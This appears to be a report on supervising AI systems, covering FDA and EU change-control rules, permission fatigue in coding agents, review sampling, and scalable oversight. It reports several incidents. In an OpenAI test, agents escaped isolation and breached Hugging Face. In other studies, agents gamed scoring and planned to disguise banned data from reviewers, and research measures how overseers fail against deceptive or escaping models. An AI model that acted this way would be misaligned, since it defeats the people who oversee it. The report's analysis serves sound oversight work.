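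The **description of modifications** lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. MedTech Dive reports that these changes should be specific and testable. It also reports that the manufacturer should state whether updates will be automatic or manual and whether every site will get the same update. For the sepsis alarm, the list might include yearly retraining on data from recent patients and a separate alert threshold for each hospital.

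The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It includes the acceptance criteria, such as a minimum sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases the alarm catches) and a minimum specificity (the share of patients without sepsis for whom it does not go off).

The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. For example, separate thresholds give each hospital an alarm suited to its patients, but a nurse who moves between hospitals may misjudge what an alert means.

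A plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses. A manufacturer that wanted to extend an adult sepsis alarm to children would have to go back to the FDA unless the original authorisation covered them. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

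Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. In the records the researchers could see, 72% of those plans included all four of a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Dabek's team call the low uptake a missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. It is unclear from the count whether the other manufacturers file a new application for each update, make only changes too small to need one, or leave their models unchanged.

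One manufacturer has published a full account of such an update. Fibresolve reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the manufacturer's staff, describes how version 2 added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. To pass, version 2 needed sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, and neither could be 10 percentage points or more below the old version's. On 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Version 2 passed, although gains that small could easily be due to chance.

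The Fibresolve test compared the two versions fairly, since both read the same scans. But the scans came from the same 300 patients on whom the company had validated version 1, and their records came from collections that closed in 2018. The result is therefore weak evidence of how either version performs on today's patients and scanners, so it can't replace monitoring. The 10-point margin could also let losses add up over several updates. If each version only has to score within 10 points of the one before, three updates that each lose 4 points would all pass and leave the device 12 points worse. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally authorised prevents this.

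### Working out whether an update passes

Suppose the protocol for the sepsis alarm demands sensitivity above 0.85, and the retrained version catches 88% of the sepsis cases in its test. That looks like a pass, but the test used a sample of patients, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. So the protocol asks for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, a cautious estimate of the true sensitivity, to be above 0.85. For a score *p* on *n* positive cases, a standard approximation is

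lower bound = *p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the test contained 400 patients with sepsis, the alarm caught 352 of them. The square root is about 0.0162, the lower bound is 0.88 − 0.032 = 0.848, and the update fails. If the test contained 600 and the alarm caught 528, the lower bound is 0.88 − 0.026 = 0.854, and the update passes. The alarm caught 88% of cases in both tests, but the larger test gives better evidence. At that rate, the update needs about 450 positive cases to pass. Roughly one stay in 15 at Michigan involved sepsis, so finding 600 cases would require records from about 9,000 stays.

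The protocol has to specify the statistical method beforehand, because the choice can decide the outcome. The formula above uses a two-sided interval. A one-sided 95% bound replaces 1.96 with 1.645, which raises the lower bound for the smaller test to 0.853, so the failed update would pass. The protocol should also limit repeated attempts. If a supplier made ten versions whose true sensitivity was exactly 0.85 and tested each on 600 new cases, the chance of at least one passing by luck would be more than one in four.

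The protocol needs a minimum specificity as well as a minimum sensitivity, because an alarm that fires for every patient has a sensitivity of 1. It may also need minimums for particular groups of patients. If only 60 of the 600 cases were people with weakened immune systems, and the alarm caught 88% of them too, the lower bound on sensitivity for that group would be about 0.80. The test would have shown that the alarm works well enough overall, but left real doubt about how well it works for these patients, in whom sepsis may be hardest to recognise.

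### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act addresses many of the same issues for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices, as well as software for hiring, credit scoring and education. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of people's tendency to rely too much on automated output.

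A sepsis alarm easily meets some of Article 14's requirements, because a clinician can dismiss any alert. Article 14 helps patients who never trigger an alert only by requiring that overseers be able to monitor the system and spot its failures. In practice, this means reviewing a sample of those patients.

Article 15(4) deals with systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any such loop. The sepsis alarm that learns from the antibiotics it prompted creates one. One remedy would be to have doctors who haven't seen the alarm's scores decide which patients in a sample had sepsis, and to train and test the alarm only on their judgments.

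Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that the developer defined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. This is close to the FDA's approach, but less developed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's existing law on medical devices. A manufacturer with an FDA-authorised plan has a good first draft of the advance description, but can't yet be sure that European assessors will accept it.

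These duties do not apply yet because an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL puts medical devices in this second group, which previously had a deadline of August 2027. A sepsis alarm sold as a high-risk medical device would therefore have until August 2028, though existing device law applies to it in the meantime.

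### When nobody can list the uses

The American and European schemes both depend on a statement of what the system is for. The test cases sample that use, the acceptance criteria define success at it, and the change plan commits the developer to staying within it. An early FDA proposal from 2019 would have required a new approval whenever the intended use changed, according to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. That rule is workable for a sepsis alarm, but the developer of a coding agent would have to either state the use so broadly that no test could cover it or seek new approval for almost every new kind of request.

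Testing also takes more cases as a tool gains uses. A tool with ten separate uses, each held to the standard in the worked example, would need about 4,500 positive cases. Collecting them would be expensive but possible. A coding agent's users keep inventing new uses, so its developer can't know how many tests are missing. Many requests also have no single correct answer, so a reviewer has to judge whether each result is a success.

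Drift also becomes harder to recognise as systems become more general. If the sepsis alarm's inputs change sharply from one week to the next, something has probably happened in the hospital. A coding agent's inputs change every week as its users move on to other work, so a shift in them is a much weaker sign of trouble.

The procedure can still work for a general model if its user confines it to a narrow job. A hospital could use a large language model only to sort referral letters by urgency, test it on past letters that doctors have already sorted, and block every other kind of request. But the supplier updates the model for all its customers, and an update that makes it better at writing code could make it worse at sorting letters. The hospital should insist on a fixed version and run its own test before moving to a new one. It should also keep the model disconnected from patient records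 and the appointment book, because a test on letters doesn't cover what the model might do with them.

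## Supervising general-purpose agents

A hospital that lets a language model only sort referral letters is using it as a narrow tool. A coding agent restricted in this way would lose most of its usefulness, so more of the oversight has to happen while the agent works or after it has finished. People can approve every action, approve only the irreversible ones, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work later. Many owners will want a mixture of these.

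### Approving every action

If a company's coding agents perform 10,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 333 hours, a full day's work for some 42 people. Few companies would pay for that, so in practice the checks get shorter. Even at ten seconds each, they would take about 28 hours.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for this kind of approval by default on most individual and team plans until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same article describes an experiment with more worrying results. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly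 dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The block rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product, which now sends most actions to an AI classifier instead of the user. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and people may take more care with their own code. But low stakes don't explain why the testers got worse during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start as at the end.

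Users also turn the requests off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The safer way to avoid constant requests is a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the agent can do little damage. But somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out. Asking fewer and larger questions may help too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though many of the plan rejections are probably about taste rather than safety.

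Even an attentive approver can miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Either step alone is harmless, but together they may leak confidential data. They argue conceptually, without experiments, that approval is only as good as the rule for when to ask for it and which earlier steps to show the reviewer.

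### Why attention fails

Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate, which usually includes watching the machine. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She also argued that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information than a person, or weigh it faster, the person can't verify the decision in real time and can judge only whether it looks acceptable. A programmer who approves code that uses an unfamiliar library is in much the same position.

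Research on watchkeeping goes back to the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report an occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Later researchers studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a highly but not perfectly reliable aid. These participants monitored less well than those without it. They overlooked events that the aid failed to flag and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

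Unlike Mackworth's dial, a permission request interrupts the person and requires an answer. The results of Anthropic's experiment still look similar, with people catching fewer problems as the session goes on. Giving people fewer decisions, chosen from those where a mistake would do the most harm, makes more sense than telling them to concentrate harder, which is unlikely to fix the decline.

### Approving only irreversible actions

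Very few actions may need approval on this basis. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by a customer's agent. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the company with 10,000 actions a day would have 80 to approve. At two minutes each, they would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, which one person could manage without rushing.

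The share of irreversible actions will be much higher for an agent that spends its day emailing customers. Claude also judged each call from limited context and couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Even a reversible mistake can do harm until someone notices it. If an agent changes a privacy setting, restoring it may take seconds, but customers' data can be exposed for a month before anyone does.

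An agent that writes code may also get around the approval rule unintentionally. Kaptein and colleagues describe one that writes its own function for sending email instead of using the company-controlled email tool. The block therefore has to be outside the agent, for example on the mail server or the database, where it applies whichever route the agent takes.

### Watching and interrupting

Live monitoring avoids the stream of approval requests, and experienced users seem to move towards it. Anthropic's study of autonomy looked at people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops),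 compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder was more sceptical, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The reasons for the interruptions fit The Decoder's view better. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions mostly serve the operating need. They show that the user was paying attention, but not that the user would have spotted a dangerous command. Users who reached 750 sessions in the roughly five months before the study appeared were also averaging about five a day, and may have worked differently from other users from the start.

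Watching agents becomes harder as they run for longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. That is longer than the half hour or so that Bainbridge gave as the limit of a person's attention when little is happening. People were also less involved in harder work. Claude classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

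An agent can do part of the supervision itself by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent is unsure, but an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask. People also can't interrupt in time to prevent harm that takes only a second, such as deleting a database.

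### Reviewing afterwards

Later review is the cheapest option. If the company checks a random 1% of its 10,000 daily actions, the work takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. The chance that reviewers see at least one of *k* bad actions is

1 − 0.99ᵏ.

If reviewers check a random 1% of actions, their chance of seeing at least one bad action is 1% when there is only one, about 10% when there are ten, and 63% when there are a hundred. The chance reaches 95% at about 300 bad actions. Random review will therefore almost always miss a single disaster, but it can find a persistent fault. An error that the agents make once a day has a 63% chance of appearing in the sample within 100 days.

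These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every bad action they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one of a hundred bad actions drops from 63% to 39%. Choosing which actions to sample can help. If 1,000 of the daily actions touch customer data and reviewers use all 100 checks on those, a bad action among them has a 10% chance of being reviewed, but the other 9,000 actions go unchecked.

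Reviewers will also do better to read whole sessions than scattered actions. Suppose a leak consists of a database read and an email in the same session, and a reviewer has to see both to recognise it. A reviewer who reads a random 1% of actions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing both. Reading a random 1% of sessions in full raises the chance to 1 in 100, for about the same amount of reading.

Programmers already use a form of later review, in which they submit a change as a pull request and a colleague normally reads it before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how this review changed at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect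 on output, it compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

The company roughly met its target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment. Meanwhile, the share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%. By these figures, the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

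The loss of human review did no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and fixes did not accumulate after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. Their comparison of developers supports a causal claim about output, but the figures on review only describe one company that was unusually keen on AI.

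Human review also seems limited in other settings. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes in public AI research code less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may explain it. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that a rising volume of changes leads developers to adopt AI review.

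### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and mostly isolated from one another, but it failed at both, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff saw several warning signs, some of them weeks earlier. The National Law Review article therefore oversimplifies when it states that the developer noticed nothing until a target began tracking the attack.

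| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| **27 June** | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
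| **5 July** | After an outage, responders found that someone had compromised an internal service | Staff took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials; testing resumed on 7 July |
| **16–17 July** | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| **19–20 July** | An alert flagged unusual account activity, and investigators found a link to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

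OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began, 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the first sighting.

The failure was partly due to a gap in monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that AI monitors already read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on this test. The company had also left out the safeguards it puts on public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI was therefore likely watching its employees' coding agents more closely than agents whose task was to break into software.

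OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible but flattering, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also might not have been enough. On 27 June, people received one and correctly worked out where the activity came from, but they let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to that decision, which seems to me a more serious failure than the missing monitors.

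OpenAI now expects staff responding to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This will sometimes stop legitimate work, but staff no longer have to justify a pause before they understand the alert.

Nobody could have supervised these agents by reading their messages in real time. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, counted 70,000 messages on the message board. Reading them all would take 194 hours at ten seconds a message. The organisations also found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents there joined the attack. Some agents recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to take part, but refusing did not alert a person.

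The independent review covered only 7 to 13 July, so it did not examine the decision of 27 June. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI redacted information the reviewers thought important, and that checking OpenAI's own report was outside their task. The account of who noticed what, and when, therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own statements.

### Letting an agent earn autonomy

An owner could supervise a new agent closely at first and less closely as it builds a good record, as a manager does with a new employee. This saves attention for the work where there is least evidence that the agent is reliable. Requiring approval for every action indefinitely may protect very little if people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's study of autonomy offers some support for this approach. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the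 average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them.

However, a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If an agent completes *n* actions without a failure, a standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit on its failure rate of about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean actions the limit is 0.3%, or up to 30 failures a day for an agent that takes 10,000 actions daily. Lowering the limit to one failure a day requires 30,000 clean actions, which take 1,000 hours to check at two minutes each. The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every failure. If they catch only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the limit after 1,000 apparently clean actions rises to about 2.2%.

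The larger objection is that the calculation depends on future work resembling past work. The vending-machine agent that Gardhouse and colleagues describe had improved in Anthropic's offices before it lost money at the *Wall Street Journal*. Even the same model can behave very differently in another set-up. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A good record in ChatGPT could therefore be a very poor guide to how the model behaves without those instructions and software, and the same doubt applies after an update to its weights.

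This objection limits earned autonomy without ruling it out. The owner can keep a separate record for each type of task, model version and set-up, and return to closer supervision when any of them changes. Rerunning old tasks on a new version would rebuild some of the record with little effort. Irreversible actions should still need approval however good the record is, because even a first failure may do serious harm that can't be undone. The owner also has to keep reviewing a random sample of actions after routine approval ends, to check whether the agent still deserves the trust.

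The people who remain responsible will need practice as well. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. If an agent's good record reduces the hours spent supervising it, some of the saved time should therefore go into exercises in which its supervisors diagnose a failure and stop the agent themselves.

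## Using AI systems to check other AI systems

Practice keeps supervisors alert, but it doesn't help once they can't tell good work from bad. Suppose the research agent proposes a new mix of training data for its successor. A reviewer could read every line of the change and still not know whether it will make the successor more or less honest. Sometimes a test can answer this. When no test can, more review time won't help, and the usual proposal is scalable oversight, a family of methods in which weaker overseers, often helped by AI, judge the work of stronger systems.

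### Debate, critique and weak supervision

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question and a weaker judge decides which is right. In a typical version, used in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the debaters argue for three rounds and can read and rebut everything argued so far. The judge then picks a winner from the transcript, without seeing the source material. A judge who would never have found a flaw alone may recognise it once an opponent points it out. This works only if a false answer is harder to defend than to expose. Engels and colleagues note that some positions may be easier to argue whether or not they are true, and that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

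Critique is a simpler method in which a second model lists the faults in a piece of work and a reviewer checks each one. Checking a fault is usually easier than finding it. For example, the model might flag 400 examples in the new training data that reward confident answers to questions nobody can answer, and the reviewer can look at those 400. If the model lists no faults, the work may be good, or the model may have missed something.

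According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude now critiques proposed changes to the company's code before they are merged. A retrospective analysis found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a gain, since all of those bugs had reached users. However, Anthropic doesn't give a false alarm rate. It also describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers missed in their own code, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Claude catches mistakes in code that Claude wrote.

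Weak-to-strong training doesn't ask the overseer to judge the strong model's answers at all. In experiments, a small model stands in for the human overseer:

1. Researchers train the weak model on correct answers.
2. The weak model labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
3. Researchers train the strong model on those labels.
4. They test the strong model on examples whose correct answers they know.

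If the strong model only copied its teacher, it would copy the mistakes too. The hope is that it already has most of the ability the task needs, and that even flawed labels are enough to bring it out. The usual measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap between teacher and ceiling. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative number. A high share doesn't guarantee high accuracy. In this example, a student that recovered 97% of the gap would still be wrong about one time in five.

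### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents improve weak-to-strong training. The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, and both teacher and student were small open models. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days. They designed their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and received a score for each attempt. They recovered 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000.

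The two efforts were not equal, because the agents had far more working hours and could submit unlimited attempts. Some of their gain may therefore have come from fitting the test. On new data, which was a better check, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. Their second-best method made the student worse on coding.

When Anthropic tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production-scale model, the score rose by only half a point, which is within the noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full write-up by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows that it had recovered 78% of the gap on the original task, not 97%. They suspect that they drew out the model's own preferences badly. One trial can't rule out the approach, but nothing so far shows that it works on the models companies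 deploy.

The agents also gamed the scoring. On mathematics, one ignored the teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some worked out the correct label by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues predicted none of this, and after they patched the environment, agents found new tricks. Anthropic says it detected the cheating and disqualified those entries.

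The larger limit is that the researchers could score every attempt because they had the correct answers, which nobody will have for work that is beyond human judgement. Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective measure, and acknowledges that most alignment problems don't. The experiment shows that agents can find training methods quickly when someone can grade the results, but it leaves the problem of overseeing work that people can't grade mostly unsolved.

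A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), also used problems that could be graded, but more practical ones. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten faults, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each fault, the agents saw their scores on three to five public tests. Their best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a goal) of the gap to a perfect score. On a further test that the agents never saw, models trained with the top method for each fault scored better than the untrained model.

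The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers addressed, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

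One early trial in the study comes closer to scalable oversight. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best solution, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it was optimising for that audit. The two models were only two points apart on a public capability index (156 and 158), so the trial provides little evidence about supervising a much stronger system.

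### When the stronger system tries to win

The agents in these studies cheated occasionally, but they weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Engels and colleagues tested overseers against opponents that had instructions to beat them. They scored both sides with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

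Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. If the opponent is rated 400 points higher, the overseer's chance is 1/(1 + 10¹), or 1 in 11. At 800 points, it is 1 in 101.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games and gave each model one rating as overseer and another as opponent. They fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability.

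| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| **Mafia** | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| **Backdoor Code** | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

Three of the results are near 1 in 11, partly by coincidence. The 1-in-11 rule applies to ratings within a game, and a 400-point gap in general ability can become a larger or smaller gap in those ratings. Debate has by far the best result, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better in debate, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing.

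The estimates already allow for chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Each step is easier than checking the final system directly, but every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and that equally capable players each win half the time. Checking the final system directly succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, so the chain succeeds only 6% of the time.

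Now suppose the final system is 800 points stronger, but the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage. A single step again succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, the overseer is effectively 200 points ahead at each step, so it wins each one 76% of the time and all four 33% of the time. Engels and colleagues likewise conclude that, in general, chains help when the task favours the overseer and a single step is best when it favours the opponent. Even with the best number of steps, they estimate that success mostly becomes less likely as the final system gets stronger. They also assume that the steps are independent, but a model that has slipped past one check may carry out the next.

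These percentages shouldn't be used as forecasts, because the players were prompted to act out deception and models such as GPT-4o are now well behind the frontier. The advice on designing checks should stay useful for longer. It is to look for tasks where the overseer starts with an advantage and where extra ability helps the overseer more than the evader. Detecting hidden faults in code may be less hopeless than the 10% suggests, since more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked but were no better at hiding them.

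### Shared blind spots

A checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. A model acting as judge will mark a shared wrong answer as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

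*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. All nine models tested as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, strong student models gained more from weak teachers whose mistakes differed from their own.

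Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap for three recent models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. For two models with the same error rate *p* and correlation *r*, the share of questions that both get wrong is

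*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions of this kind and gets 80 wrong, and an equally accurate model checks its answers.

| | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | Correlated errors (*r* = 0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| **Share both get wrong** | 0.64% | 4.76% |
| **Mistakes the checker approves** | about 6 of 80 | about 48 of 80 |
| **Mistakes the checker catches** | about 74 | about 32 |

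A checker that is right 92% of the time overall would catch only 40% of this agent's mistakes. The two models are wrong together 7.4 times as often as independent models would be, close to the 7.7 times that Hossain and colleagues measured. Anyone who judges the checker by its overall accuracy will badly overestimate the protection it gives.

Extra checkers add less evidence than the same number of independent judges would, because their errors are correlated. By one statistical measure, the three models provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, and a separate panel of ten judges built from smaller open models is equivalent to 3.5. Using a checker from another company doesn't reliably fix this, since errors were about as correlated between companies as among Google's Gemini models. A different type of checker may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*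 (2026) found correlated errors between language models and "decision models", a separate kind of AI judge.

Mixing strong and weak models brought in more independent evidence, since the correlation between the leading models and the small open ones was only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66% of the time. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, while a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3%.

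Some of the measured overlap may come from faulty answer keys. If a benchmark's "correct" answer is wrong, every good judge will appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key barely changed the result for their ten open-model judges. But the leading models disagree with the key on only about 8% of questions, so a few bad labels could account for a much larger share of their overlap. The true correlation could well be below 0.56, though it is unlikely to be near zero.

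The owner of an agent can measure the overlap directly by counting how many of the agent's known mistakes the checker approves. A random sample is inefficient, because 100 answers from an agent that is 92% accurate contain only about eight mistakes. It is better to collect mistakes from past incidents and add deliberate faults. Chen and colleagues' study could use such a check, because its agents, the monitor that approved their code, and the model that confirmed suspected cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8.

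### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a second model can scan it for signs of trouble. The reasoning can reveal an intention that the finished work doesn't. In the August study, a monitor read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping random variation would raise its score. Without the reasoning, that looks like ordinary replication, but one agent had written that it was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents wrote down how they would disguise banned training data to get it past the reviewer.

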